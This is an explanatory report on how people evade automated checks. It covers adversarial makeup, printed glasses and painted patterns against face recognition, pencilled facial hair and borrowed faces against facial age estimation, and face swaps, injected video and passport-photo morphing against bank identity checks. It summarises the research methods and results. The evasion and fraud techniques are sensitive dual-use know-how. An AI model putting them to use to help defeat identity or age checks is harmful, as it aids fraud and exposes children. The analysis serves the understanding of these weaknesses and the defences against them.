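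Well-behaved bots can identify themselves with digital signatures. Bots have long been able to state a name when they request a page, but any other bot can copy the name. To use signatures, the company that runs an agent keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. The agent signs each request, including the site's address and the time, with the private key, and the site uses the public key to check that the request came from that company. The signature doesn't prove that the company or its customer means well, but the site knows which company to complain to and can block its key.

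Having agents sign their requests requires no effort from human visitors, but sites may block agents from small developers whose keys they don't recognise. It does little to catch abusive bots, which leave their requests unsigned. Sites still have to decide how to treat unsigned visitors, who include nearly all of their human ones.

### When customers send programs

A CAPTCHA tests whether a visitor is human as a proxy for whether the visitor is honest, and for a long time that was a reasonable approximation. PPC Land's *ai agents are now buying things and fraud looks identical* describes AI agents that log into accounts and complete purchases for real shoppers, with behaviour that looks mechanically the same as an automated attack. It cites a figure from HUMAN, a security company that sells bot detection, that traffic from such agents grew by 7,851% in 2025. The increase started from almost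 nothing, and *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web*, a summary of the same data, notes that agents remained a tiny percentage of the total.

Even a few such customers change what counts as an error. Suppose a concert hall allows four tickets per person. A customer's AI agent that buys two follows the rule, while a tout who pays people to solve CAPTCHAs and buys 400 breaks it. A test that perfectly distinguished humans from bots would block the agent and admit the tout's workers. A limit on each account or payment card would allow the agent's purchase and prevent the tout's, unless the tout could cheaply obtain a hundred accounts and cards.

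## Makeup, glasses and painted patterns against face recognition

Unlike a bot, a person walking past a camera can change only their appearance. Researchers and artists have tried makeup, printed glasses, stickers and face paint, and some of these disguises have worked very well in tests. How well a disguise works depends on which part of the system it targets and how easily the system recognises the bare face.

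### From a face to a match

*Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition* (Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues, 2025) divides face recognition into four steps. First, the software scans the image for faces and puts a box around each one. It then finds the eyes, nose and mouth and uses them to turn the face to a standard, front-on position. Next, a neural network converts the aligned face into a vector, a list of numbers describing it. Finally, the software compares that vector with stored ones. A phone compares a face only with its owner's, while a police camera compares each passer-by with everyone on a watchlist.

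Most systems measure how alike two vectors are by the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results, and |a| is the length of a. The similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Vectors in real systems typically contain 512, 1,024 or 2,048 numbers, but three are enough to show how a match fails. Each made-up vector below has a length of 5, and the threshold is 0.50.

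| Photograph | Vector | Similarity to stored photo | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored photo | (3, 4, 0) | | |
| Same person, bare face | (0, 4, 3) | 16/25 = 0.64 | match |
| Same person, with makeup | (3, 0, 4) | 9/25 = 0.36 | no match |
| Stranger | (4, −3, 0) | 0/25 = 0 | no match |

The makeup only has to lower the similarity score from 0.64 to below 0.50 to prevent a match. If a blurred photo starts at 0.52, very little makeup is enough, but a sharp photo that starts at 0.90 may still match under heavy makeup.

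### Hiding from the detector

Face recognition software has to find a face before it can compare it with others. In 2010, the artist Adam Harvey targeted this first step with a set of makeup and hair designs called CV Dazzle, named after the bold patterns that disguised the size and direction of ships in the First World War. Harvey explains in *CV Dazzle* that the designs targeted the Viola-Jones detector, which nearly everyone used at the time. It looked for typical patterns of light and dark, such as dark areas around the eyes, shadow under the nose and symmetry between left and right. Each part of an image had to pass 20 to 25 rounds of tests, and the detector discarded any part that failed one.

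Harvey used hair and makeup to swap the light and dark areas of the face. He tested five looks against four versions of the detector. Four looks defeated every version, and the fifth defeated all but the version for faces seen from the side. The tests used still photographs lit like passport photos, and he warns that overhead light would change the results.

Sharif and colleagues, the source of the terms dodging and impersonation, attacked the same detector mathematically. They altered the pixels of 20 portraits so that the faces would fail the detector's first round of tests, and 19 went undetected. When they also added items such as a blond wig, glasses and a winter hat, all 20 went undetected, and the average change per pixel fell from 16 brightness steps to 3. They did this only on digital images and never had anyone wear the resulting accessories.

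Security systems dropped Viola-Jones between about 2013 and 2016 and now use neural networks to find faces. Since 2016, Harvey has advised against using his first five looks. He made two more in 2020 for the newer detectors, but his table of results covers only the first five. He also designed HyperFace, a textile pattern full of decoy faces for Viola-Jones to detect. He says he never sold it because its value as camouflage was temporary.

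Writers often confuse detecting a face with matching it to a person. The South China Morning Post reported that Harvey's makeup could stop most facial recognition algorithms from reading the wearer's face. Harvey never claimed this for the original designs. Researchers sometimes still test against the older Viola-Jones detector. *Novel AI Camera Camouflage* (Noever and McKee, 2024) describes subtle changes around the brow, nose bridge and jawline as a way to evade modern systems. Its tests used Viola-Jones-style detectors and two commercial services, so they are weak evidence of how the changes would work against a current police camera.

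### Printed glasses

A disguise that leaves the face detectable has to defeat the matcher. Sharif and colleagues did this in 2016 with eyeglass frames, against models whose inner workings they knew. They first tested digital changes to any pixel of the face, and every attempt at dodging or impersonation succeeded. The changes averaged 1.7 brightness steps per pixel, too small to see. But when they printed such a pattern and scanned it back in, the colours were off by an average of 22.9 steps, about 13 times the size of the original change.

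They therefore made much larger changes and confined them to the frames, which covered about 6.5% of the image. To choose the colours, they solved a problem of this form:

minimise Σ loss(x + r) + κ₁ × roughness(r) + κ₂ × unprintability(r)

Here r is the pattern on the frames, and the sum runs over many photographs x of the wearer so that the pattern doesn't depend on one pose. The loss is low when the model gives the wrong answer that the wearer wants. Roughness penalises sharp contrasts between neighbouring pixels, which a camera tends to blur, and unprintability penalises colours that the printer can't produce. The constants κ₁ and κ₂ weight the two penalties. In each round of the search, the program shifted and tilted the frames slightly, because real glasses move on the nose. Printing a pair cost about 22 cents.

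Three of the researchers wore the glasses in front of two models, one trained to recognise 10 people and the other 143. They dodged recognition in 80% to 100% of photographs. Impersonation succeeded in 16% to 100%, depending heavily on the target. A 41-year-old man passed as the actress Milla Jovovich in 88% of his photographs, while a colleague passed as the actor Clive Owen in only 16%. With a threshold strict enough to stop ordinary false acceptances, those two figures fell to 48% and zero.

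The 80% result came from a man who had to wear larger frames, because the first pair never fooled the smaller model. He was the only person wearing glasses in that model's training photographs, and the researchers suspect it had learned to associate glasses with him.

The experiment took place in a room without outside windows, at a fixed distance from the camera, and the wearers kept a neutral expression. The models were also easier to fool than today's because they output the most likely name from a short list, so a wearer could dodge recognition by making any other name on the list more likely. Zheng, Fan and colleagues (2021) note in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Face Recognition* that newer models compare vectors and are trained on tens of thousands of people, and they cite tests in which the glasses failed against these models. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2019) had already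 produced glasses that were more reliable and less conspicuous than the first kind, described in *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*.

Zheng and colleagues tried to design a forehead sticker that would still work when printed and worn, by simulating more of the changes that make such patterns fail. They trained a small network to predict how the sticker's colours would look after printing and photographing. Their program also bent and rotated the sticker, changed the lighting and used photographs with different expressions. It then searched for a pattern that lowered the wearer's average similarity across all these conditions, starting with the easier ones.

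Newer matchers can still fail. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) describes a printed patch that defeated ArcFace, a widely used matcher, when people wore it. The patch was designed using only the scores that ArcFace returned. *From Pixels to Reality* (2026) demonstrates a pattern shown on a phone screen that stopped a working face recognition camera from recognising authorised users. At a locked door, this only keeps the user out. It would be useful against surveillance, but a bystander is likely to notice a patch or a phone beside someone's face.

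Most of the evidence comes from laboratories. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) cites 26 papers that tested physical disguises under controlled conditions and only four that tested them under uncontrolled conditions on complete systems, such as phones and payment apps.

### Natural makeup in a corridor

In *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup* (2021), Guetta, Shabtai and colleagues tried to design makeup that would fool face recognition without an airport guard noticing the disguise. They designed it using one model, FaceNet, and relied on transfer to fool another, ArcFace, which they treated as a black box.

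FaceNet learns from photographs in sets of three, two of one person and one of somebody else. Training pushes the network towards vectors that satisfy

|f(a) − f(p)|² + α ≤ |f(a) − f(n)|²

where f(a) and f(p) are the vectors of the two matching photographs, f(n) is the stranger's, and α is a safety margin. In other words, a person's photographs should be closer to each other than to anyone else's. Guetta and colleagues reversed the goal. They calculated which parts of a participant's face would, if altered, do most to move its vector away from the participant's other photographs and towards a stranger's. This gave them a heatmap of the face, with the most important areas standing out.

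The researchers added virtual makeup to the area of the face most important for recognition, checked whether FaceNet still recognised the person, and repeated this until it didn't. They used only everyday techniques and colours, such as brown contouring, blush, lipstick and reshaped eyebrows. A makeup artist then copied the result onto the participant's face. For comparison, each participant also wore natural-looking makeup in randomly chosen places.

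On digital photographs, the chosen makeup fooled both models for all 20 participants, while the random makeup never fooled either model. The random makeup was slightly more intense on average, so the placement mattered more than the amount.

For the live test, the ten men and ten women, aged 20 to 28, each walked down a corridor past two cameras three times, once in each condition. The system held two photographs of each person, along with a standard collection of several thousand other faces. The table shows how often the system identified the person, as a percentage of the frames in which it detected a face.

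| | No makeup | Random makeup | Chosen makeup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 42.61% | 31.69% | 0.90% |
| Men | 52.53% | 35.78% | 1.53% |
| All | 47.57% | 33.73% | 1.22% |

Even without makeup, the system identified people in fewer than half of the frames, as the first column shows. Movement, camera angle and uneven light probably all lowered the similarity scores, so that many frames were already near or below the threshold. Missed detections can't be the reason, because the count excludes them.

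However, the system needed only seven matching frames to raise an alert. At the average rates, a walk with 100 usable frames would produce about 48 matches for a bare face, 34 with random makeup and one with the chosen makeup. If the seven frames didn't have to be consecutive, the system would normally have caught the first two walkers and missed the third.

Each participant walked only once in each condition, so chance differences between walks affect the individual results. One woman's identification rate rose from 49.5% to 54.5% when she wore random makeup, while another's fell from 34.7% to 4.4%, so the average effect of random makeup is rather uncertain. The effect of the chosen makeup is much clearer, since the system identified each person wearing it in at most 5.3% of frames. But the experiment tested only one target model, in one corridor, with a professional makeup artist and a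 design made for each face.

### Painted patterns on real faces

In *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026), Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues looked for a painted pattern that ordinary people could copy. They used only stripes and chevrons, which are easy to paint, and used the gradient to adjust the widths, angles and colours to lower the similarity scores as far as possible. The same pattern had to work on every face. They optimised patterns on four models and tested the best ones on ten.

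The researchers first had an image generator, GPT-5.2, add the patterns to existing portraits and tested the models on the edited images. Three painters then applied selected patterns to 20 volunteers, taking five to ten minutes a face. The researchers took 1,120 photographs in five poses and at two distances. Accuracy here means how reliably a model recognised that photographs showed the same person.

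| | Mean accuracy, generated images | Mean accuracy, real faces |
|---|---|---|
| No paint | 0.99 | 0.995 |
| Random pattern | 0.880 | 0.949 |
| Best stripes in a limited set of colours | 0.693 | 0.828 |
| Best chevrons in any colour | 0.262 | 0.802 |

Optimising the pattern helped on real faces. The best chevrons caused about four times as many errors as the random pattern, but the models were still right about 80% of the time, compared with the 26% predicted by the simulation.

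Scores varied widely around these averages. Two versions of FaceNet, the model Guetta and colleagues had used to design their makeup, fell to 0.553 and 0.487 against the chevrons. Five of the ten models stayed above 0.90, including all three transformers. Borsukiewicz and colleagues say that larger convolutional networks, which analyse an image through many small overlapping patches, also held up well. But size did not predict resistance among three convolutional networks from the same family, trained on the same data. The smallest scored 0.972, the middle one 0.801 and the largest 0.950.

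Ordinary glasses didn't help either. Participants who kept their glasses on were easier to recognise, by 1.88 percentage points on average.

### Why the simulation was so wrong

In simulation, the largest convolutional network scored 0.117 against the chevrons, but on real painted faces it scored 0.950. Small painting errors are unlikely to explain the gap. When the researchers slightly varied the colours, widths and angles on a computer, accuracy changed by less than one percentage point for most models and by no more than 4.3 points for any. Larger errors, or the way paint looks on a curved, moving face, could have mattered more.

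A more likely cause is that the real photographs were easy to match. The researchers took all of a volunteer's pictures on the same day, at high quality and in even light, so the pictures were very similar even before any paint was applied. The simulation started from a public collection of portraits in which the same person can look quite different from one picture to the next. Without paint, the models scored about 99% on both sets, but accuracy measures only which side of the threshold a comparison falls on, not how far it is from the threshold. The paint lowered the similarity scores on real faces, but in most cases not enough to cross the threshold.

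The image generator may also have contributed, because it redraws the picture rather than laying paint over a photograph, and can change the face a little. Borsukiewicz and colleagues checked this by having it redraw portraits without adding a pattern. The models still recognised nearly all of the copies, although the similarity scores showed that they weren't identical to the originals. This check doesn't rule out larger changes when the generator also has to paint the face.

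The simulation was better at ranking the patterns than at predicting their effect. Both the simulation and the test on real faces ranked the chevrons first, the stripes second and the random pattern last. A designer could use the simulation to choose between patterns, but its predicted 26% would badly mislead a protester who relied on it.

### Why the two experiments can't be compared

It is tempting to set the two results side by side and conclude that natural makeup cuts recognition by 97% and face paint by 19%. But the difference could come almost entirely from the starting conditions. Suppose that a disguise always lowers the similarity by 0.25 and the threshold is 0.45:

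| | Bare face | Disguised | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posed photograph | 0.85 | 0.60 | still a match |
| Frame from a corridor camera | 0.60 | 0.35 | no match |

The same disguise fails completely in one setting and succeeds completely in the other.

The experiments also used different methods and measures. Guetta and colleagues designed makeup for each face and counted the video frames in which the system picked the right person out of thousands. Borsukiewicz and colleagues painted the same pattern on everyone and measured whether models could tell that photographs showed the same person. They also set each model's threshold using photographs of bare faces taken that day, which favored the models.

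The corridor system used a 100-layer network closely related to the one that scored 0.950 against the chevrons. The similarity fits the idea that the setting matters a great deal, but doesn't prove it, because the makeup was different too.

Petrelli and colleagues studied a case between these extremes. They developed seven disguises from 120 ideas by designers, who ignored how the software works. When 14 people walked through a corridor and a hall, recognition worked so poorly that the researchers moved the main test, with 39 people, to a camera facing an access gate. Their results led them to suspect that most of the effect in earlier experiments came from the calculated pattern rather than the glasses, mask or makeup that carried it. The random makeup results from the corridor experiment also suggest this.

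Live systems have improved since then. In the National Physical Laboratory's 2026 street test, the software recognised most passers-by even at its strictest threshold. Although that test counted people walking past rather than single frames, it suggests that a current police camera is much better at recognising undisguised faces than the one in the 2021 corridor. Neither makeup experiment tested such a system.

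Strict matching thresholds would help the wearer. Several of the painted volunteers said that they couldn't unlock their phones with Face ID. Borsukiewicz and colleagues suggest that phones require a very high similarity because letting in a stranger would be so harmful. They also expect paint to work better against searches of very large databases, where a stranger's photograph is more likely to score higher than the wearer's own. Paint may work less well against a police search that shows an officer a list of possible matches, since the right person can still appear lower down the list.

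### Makeup at protests

People have worn face paint at protests for years, but there is almost no evidence on whether it protected them. The Moscow Times (2020) covered activists who painted their faces to protest against facial recognition in Moscow and draw attention to the city's more than 170,000 surveillance cameras. Paint can draw attention to cameras even if it doesn't fool them. Coda Story published an account by a volunteer medic who wore clown-style paint to a demonstration and noted that protests often ban bandanas.

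Interest grew during the protests after the murder of George Floyd in 2020, when pictures of painted faces spread across social media, as Sharma reported. Into The Gloss' *The Makeup Disrupting Protest Surveillance Tech* (2020) suggested experimenting until Instagram filters no longer worked on the wearer's face. This test only checks whether one app can find a face. A police system with a better detector may find it easily, and the test doesn't check whether a system can match the face to a person. Harvey himself warned at the time that the dazzle patterns wouldn't trick newer algorithms, according to Digital Trends' *‘Dazzle’ makeup won’t trick facial recognition. Here’s what experts say will*.

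Experts interviewed by Communications of the ACM disagreed about how well such makeup works but agreed that few people use it. One, the computer scientist John Magee, pointed out that it attracts attention. A police officer can more easily spot and follow someone wearing it. Natural-looking makeup avoids that problem, but the version that worked in the corridor required a surrogate model, a heatmap and a makeup artist.

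Dazed linked a revival of interest in 2025 to American immigration raids and Britain's growing use of facial recognition vans. It also described police matching footage of protesters with photographs from social media. Saved footage makes evasion harder, because investigators can search it again whenever better software comes out and can pick the clearest of hundreds of frames. In the corridor test, even the best makeup occasionally failed to prevent a match.

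A wearer usually can't find out which software is in use or whether the disguise worked. Schneier on Security's *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* (2026) argues that there is no reason to trust clothing sold for this purpose unless it has been seriously tested, and that a software update could defeat a design that had passed testing.

No published test shows that a makeup pattern someone could copy from a picture reliably defeats a current system. The best-tested such pattern still left five of ten models above 90% accuracy, though the test conditions favoured the models. Borsukiewicz and colleagues acknowledge that covering the face is simpler and gives stronger anonymity. The American Civil Liberties Union recommends masks, bandanas and sunglasses to protesters, according to L.A. TACO. Paint may be the only option left where the law forbids masks. A British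 bill proposed in 2025 would let police ban face coverings at protests.

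## Makeup, props and borrowed faces against age checks

Many websites that have to keep children out ask visitors to show their face to a camera, and software estimates an age from the picture. A child can pass by looking old enough or by finding somebody else who does. They don't need to hide their identity or resemble a particular person because, unlike face matching, this check doesn't compare the face with a stored photograph.

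### From a face to an age

A facial age estimator is a model that takes an image x and returns an age f(x). The site compares that age with its limit, τ:

accept if f(x) ≥ τ

Some models return a number directly. Others give a probability for each age group, and the software averages the groups, weighted by those probabilities. Suppose a model gives a 12-year-old's face a 50% chance of belonging to the group aged 3 to 9, 40% for 10 to 19, and 10% for 20 to 29. With the midpoints of the groups as their ages, the estimate is

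0.5 × 6 + 0.4 × 14.5 + 0.1 × 24.5 = 11.25

and a limit of 13 keeps the child out. If drawn-on stubble moves 20 percentage points from the youngest group to the oldest, the estimate rises to 14.95 and the child gets in. The model still rates the child as more likely to be under 20 than over.

Stubble can have this effect because the model learned from labelled photographs, in which beards and lipstick appear mostly on adults. Both are easier to learn than subtler signs of age. A beard is real evidence of age because young children can't grow one, whereas lipstick is just more common among older people. But a child can fake either in a minute with an eyebrow pencil or a parent's makeup. PDFrate had a similar weakness because it treated files without fonts as suspicious, and fonts are easy to add.

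### Four disguises, seven models

Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Face Age Verification Vulnerabilities Under Simple Appearance Manipulations*, measured how often such disguises work. They used software to draw beard stubble, a moustache, eye makeup or lipstick on photographs of underage people from three public collections. The drawings were deliberately crude, like something a child could do with a marker. Each face appeared once bare and once in each disguise, with nothing else changed.

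Seven models then estimated the people's ages. The age limit was 13, a common minimum on social media. Three were vision models built to analyse faces, two were adapted from models that link pictures with text, and two were general-purpose models that the researchers asked how old the person looked. On photographs of undisguised people above and below the limit, the best model was wrong by an average of 3.2 years and the worst by 9.0.

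The main measure was the flip rate, the share of children whom a model correctly rejected without a disguise but accepted with one. The table gives averages over all the models and collections. The last column comes from a separate test in which an image generator added more realistic versions of the disguises.

| Disguise | Flip rate, drawn | Change in estimated age, drawn | Flip rate, realistic |
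|---|---|---|---|
| Beard or stubble | 20.8% | +2.9 years | 36.3% |
| Lipstick | 9.9% | +1.6 years | 8.8% |
| Eye makeup | 4.8% | −0.2 years | 9.8% |
| Moustache | 2.5% | +0.1 years | 15.7% |

The models differed widely. On MiVOLO, one of the vision models, stubble flipped the result for 42.5% to 61.4% of children, depending on the collection. On LLaVA-1.6, a general-purpose model, it did so for 0.2% to 7.3%. SigLIP2 was most vulnerable to lipstick, with a flip rate of up to 39.5%. In one example, stubble got a six-year-old past four of the seven models, and red lipstick got a six-year-old past five.

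A disguise could also backfire. MiVOLO rejected more children with the moustache than without it, and on two of the collections the moustache lowered its average age estimate by 0.4 years. A child can't tell which model a site uses, so they can't know whether facial hair will help.

The disguises worked better for some groups of children than for others, so a site that relied on one of these models would protect some groups less well. The researchers broke the results down by race and gender for only one collection. In that collection, stubble got 24.0% of Indian and 23.7% of Black children past the models, compared with 13.9% of East Asian children. Eye makeup worked for 4.8% of girls and 2.4% of boys, and lipstick for 10.2% of girls and 7.8% of boys. With the moustache, the rates for girls and boys differed by only 0.1 percentage points.

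Sarridis and colleagues also tried to make the models harder to fool. They left each model unchanged but trained a small new classifier on the features it extracted from faces, using training data that included some disguised children. When disguised pictures made up 1% of the underage examples, a MiVOLO-based classifier trained the ordinary way rejected only 59.2% of children in the disguise that fooled it most. A training method called BPA, which groups similar images and changes how much weight each group gets, raised this to 93.0%. It also cut the flip rate for stubble from about 34% to 3.7%. With BPA, the stubble flip rate across all seven models was between 0.7% and 5.8%.

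This is a large improvement for very few extra pictures, but the classifiers were trained and tested on the same four disguises, so they might still fail against a new one. Both measures also covered only underage faces, so a classifier that rejected everybody would score perfectly. The results therefore don't show whether the retrained classifiers reject more young adults with real stubble.

The study used only digital disguises on existing photographs, and none of the seven models was a commercial age-check product. Simulations can greatly exaggerate the effect of a real disguise, as they did in the face-paint experiment. Sarridis and colleagues acknowledge that a deployed system might also use account activity or other signals to correct a wrong estimate.

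### How British children say they get past

Internet Matters' *The Online Safety Act* (2026), a report by a British online-safety organisation, draws on a survey of 1,270 children aged 9 to 16 and their parents in September and October 2025. Of the children, 46% thought age checks were easy to get past and 17% thought they were difficult. About a third (32%) said they had got past one in the previous two months. Most of the methods they reported had nothing to do with fooling a face model:

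| Method | Share of all children | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| False birth date | 13% | The site takes the visitor's word |
| Someone else's login | 9% | The account belongs to someone else |
| Someone else's device | 8% | The device belongs to someone else |
| Virtual private network (VPN) | 7% | The visitor appears to be in another country |
| Someone else's ID | 6% | The document belongs to someone else |
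| Random photo in a face check | 3% | The model sees a different face |

Only the last method targets facial age estimation. Even then, the model may correctly estimate the age of the person in the photo, but that isn't the person being checked. This is a presentation attack, in the terms used earlier.

The 3% figure may make face checks look harder to beat than they are, because many children had never faced one. Just over half (53%) had recently been asked their age, and 37% of those had used a face check, which is about a fifth of the whole sample. If the children who used a random photo were all in that fifth, roughly one in seven of those who faced a check got past one this way.

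Many children don't need a disguise because nobody checks their face. A later survey for the same organisation, reported in Lai's *One year of the Protection of Children Codes* (2026), found that 33% of children aged 9 to 12 used TikTok, 24% Snapchat and 23% Instagram, all of which have a minimum age of 13. The *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) by Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, explains that the Online Safety Act doesn't require sites to enforce that kind of minimum age with strong checks.

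In the Internet Matters survey, 17% of parents said they had actively helped their child get past an age check, and another 9% said they had allowed it. One 12-year-old girl said her mother had used her own ID so that the girl could livestream on TikTok.

Ofcom's research gives a much lower figure for evasion. Only 5% of children said they had bypassed an age gate, although 16% believed they could, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Ofcom warns children remain exposed to online safety risks across platforms*. Part of the gap between the surveys may come from what each one counted, since a child who types in a false birth date may not think of it as bypassing anything. Both surveys also rely on children admitting to breaking a rule, and Ofcom warns that its evidence may miss some evasion for this reason.

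### The boy with the moustache

Internet Matters also held seven focus groups in February 2026, with 23 children and 21 parents. One mother said she had caught her 12-year-old son drawing a moustache on himself with an eyebrow pencil, and that a platform had verified him as 15 (Euronews, 2026).

The boy did get through, but the moustache may not have been the reason. Another 12-year-old in the focus groups said that Roblox had estimated his age at 15, and he didn't mention any disguise. In the tests by Sarridis and colleagues, the models accepted on average about 12% of underage faces with no disguise. They accepted about the same share with a drawn moustache, because the moustache raised the models' age estimates for some children and lowered them for others. About ten of every 12 children who pass with a drawn moustache would have passed without it.

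The boy may have had better odds than that, because he was close to 13, whereas many of the children tested were much younger, and his moustache may have looked more convincing than the crude overlay. The realistic moustaches flipped the result for 15.7% of children. Nobody has said which model the platform used. But families are more likely to remember a trick that worked than one that failed, so even several such stories can't be used to estimate a success rate.

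The survey has no figure for drawn-on facial hair, although the report's summary mentions it in the same sentence as the 32%. The Age Verification Providers Association, the vendors' trade body, says in its *Response to Internet Matters report* that it asked Internet Matters about this and learned that the examples came only from the focus groups.

### Learning the rule at school

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required platforms to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts, which gave children there a strong reason to experiment with ways around age checks. For *From Phreaking to Sneaking* (2026), Nansen, Sandberg and colleagues held five focus groups with 15 children aged 12 to 16 during the first months of the ban. The title compares the children with "phreaks", hobbyists who worked out in the 1960s that certain tones would get them free phone calls.

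Several children described tricks for getting past face checks. One girl said a friend had worn red lipstick, and another had heard of someone who passed in a Santa beard. A 14-year-old boy scanned his face in the dark, looking serious and sucking in his cheeks. A 16-year-old boy did the scan for his little sister. Another described playing a YouTube video of someone else's face scan on a phone held up to the camera.

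None of this takes technical knowledge. The children picked up tips from friends, social media, web searches and rumours, then tried them. One 15-year-old had heard that people used mascara to draw facial hair, and that with any facial hair "it automatically thinks they're an adult". He overstated the effect, but he was roughly right about which feature mattered, without using a surrogate model or taking any measurements. The Santa beard also shows that a disguise doesn't have to convince a human, just as a coin acceptor doesn't check the picture on a coin.

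Children can easily test an age check by trial and error when the penalty for failing is small. A 12-year-old British girl told Internet Matters that TikTok banned her for ten minutes whenever its software detected that she was too young to stream live, after which she could start again. But this method is poor at showing which tricks work. The boy in the dark changed the lighting, his expression and the shape of his cheeks at the same time, so we can't tell which change helped, if any did. Useless tricks can spread along with good ones, because a child who tries one might have passed anyway.

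Simpler methods were enough for many of the Australian children. Some said no platform had checked them, and others got their accounts back within days or opened new ones with a false age. Nansen and colleagues cite a survey of parents by the country's online safety regulator in which around seven in ten children with accounts on several major platforms still had access. The survey didn't measure how many of them fooled a face check, and the focus groups can't show this either, since they were small, drew on middle-class city children and included many second-hand stories. Some children chose not to try, including a 13-year-old girl who thought she wouldn't look old enough and that the rules were probably there for a reason.

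### What vendors and regulators say

The Age Verification Providers Association argues that most of the evasion in the British survey is not a failure of its members' technology. It says a site that accepts a typed birth date has no real age check, and it compares borrowed logins and devices to an adult buying restricted goods for a child. Both points fit the survey's figures, though the association has an interest in making them.

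The association's answer to the moustache is less convincing. It says good liveness detection should stop both a pencilled moustache and a cartoon character, and it blames poor deployment when one gets through. Liveness detection could well stop a cartoon character or a video on a phone, because neither is a live person. But a boy with a pencilled moustache is a live person, so the system needs a better age estimate or some way to detect the makeup to reject him. The association's other suggestions, such as limiting retries and watching account activity, would do more against makeup.

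Ofcom examined 32 services, which together completed more than 69 million age checks between July and December 2025, and found that some lacked basic protections. Facial age estimation was the method they offered most often. Some had no liveness detection, and some had no "challenge age", a threshold set above the minimum age so that anyone estimated to be younger than it has to pass a second check. In December 2025, about a tenth of people aged 15 to 17 still used dating services that had age checks. Those services have since begun adding both protections.

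A challenge age makes a disguise less useful. Suppose a site has a limit of 16 and a challenge age of 20, and its model puts a child's bare face at 14. Stubble that adds 2.9 years, the average in the simulated tests, would raise the estimate to 16.9, which is over the limit but still triggers the second check. On MiVOLO, stubble added an average of 8.6 years in one collection, which would take the child past both ages. The challenge age also inconveniences young adults, since everyone the model puts between 16 and 20 has to pass the second check.

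Britain will face this trade-off when its planned ban on social media for under-16s takes effect, which the government expects in spring 2027. The regulator, Ofcom, published its advice in *Rapid assessment of highly effective age assurance at 16* (2026). According to Telecompaper's *Ofcom recommends photo ID needed for social media age checks*, the advice names four suitable methods: facial age estimation, banking checks, digital ID and photo ID. Some 16- and 17-year-olds have no valid photo ID, so they could struggle to prove they are old enough. *UK social media ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that many adults will have to prove their age too.

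A more accurate model would still have passed the 16-year-old who scanned his own face for his sister, because he was a live person of the right age and the site could not detect that someone else would use the account.

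## Synthetic faces and injected video against identity checks

A child can get past an age check with any adult's face, but a bank that opens accounts online has to verify the applicant's identity. It asks for a selfie and a picture of a passport or driving licence, and software compares the two. Banks call this a know-your-customer (KYC) check. Impersonating someone used to require a mask or a close resemblance. Fraudsters can now use software to replace their own faces with a victim's in live video, and send the bank that video in place of the camera feed.

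### Where a fake can enter

A remote identity check usually has four steps, and a fake can enter at any of them.

| Step | What the bank wants to know | How a fake gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Document | Is this passport or licence genuine? | Forged or altered document |
| Selfie | What does the applicant look like? | Prepared video replaces the camera's signal |
| Liveness test | Is a live person in front of the camera? | Photo, screen, mask or convincing synthetic video |
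| Match | Does the selfie show the person in the document? | Face swap or lookalike |

Someone who puts their own photo on a forged licence is a live person and matches the document, so only the document check can stop them. A stolen passport is genuine, so the later steps have to catch the fraud. The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) describes attacks in which fraudsters steal, buy or forge a document, make a face swap to match its photo and feed the result into the check. They also vary their devices and network addresses so that the bank can't easily link a batch of applications.

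In a presentation attack, a real camera photographs something fake, and the picture may show signs of this. A screen has a visible grid of pixels, paper reflects light evenly, and a flat face doesn't change shape as a real one does when it turns. Passive liveness detection checks an ordinary selfie for these signs. Active liveness detection also requires the person to do something, such as turn their head.

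Injected video has no paper edges or screen glare to reveal it, because nobody held a fake up to the camera. It may even be a perfect recording of the real account holder, so the bank has to check where the video came from as well as what it shows. Checking the source alone doesn't stop presentation attacks, such as wearing a mask in front of a genuine phone, because the camera signal is genuine.

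Liveness tests still help a little against injection, since the injected video has to pass them too. An unexpected request to look left will expose a recording, but not a real-time face swap, which copies the fraudster's own movements. Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues (2025) warn in *Digital Identity Guidelines*, the US standards institute's rules for identity checks, that liveness tests are "not sufficient to address all possible cases" of injection.

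### One passport photo, two people

A fraudster can also put a fake photo in the identity document itself, long before the check. In face morphing, software blends photographs of two people into one face that resembles both. One of them, perhaps somebody with a clean record, uses the blended photo to apply for a genuine passport, which both people can then use.

The similarity measure from face matching explains why this works. If two faces have vectors of equal length at an angle θ, and the morph's vector lies halfway between them, its similarity to each is

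cos(θ / 2)

Two strangers whose vectors are at right angles have a similarity of 0, but each has a similarity of cos 45° = 0.71 to the morph, well above the threshold of 0.50 used in the earlier example. If the two people look somewhat alike, with a similarity of 0.50, each has a similarity of 0.87 to the morph.

Real morphs do worse than this, because the network doesn't place a blended picture exactly halfway between the two faces and no one looks exactly the same in two photographs. Suppose a traveller's live picture has a similarity of 0.85 to the photo used in the morph. If the differences are unrelated to the accomplice's face, the live picture scores about 0.71 × 0.85 = 0.60 against the morph, which is still a match. If a poorer live picture has a similarity of only 0.64, the score is 0.45 and the morph fails. A threshold of 0.75 would stop morphs of two such strangers, but it would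 also turn away genuine travellers with old passport photos.

Some morph detectors examine only the passport photo, looking for traces of blending such as a double edge around the iris or unnaturally smooth skin. A careful fraudster can retouch these traces, and printing and rescanning the photo can blur them. Other detectors also use a trusted live picture. They subtract the live face's vector from the passport face's vector and examine the difference. For an honest traveller, the difference should come mostly from age and lighting, but for a morph it points towards the accomplice's face. This method suits a staffed border gate better than a remote check, where the fraudster may have faked the selfie as well.

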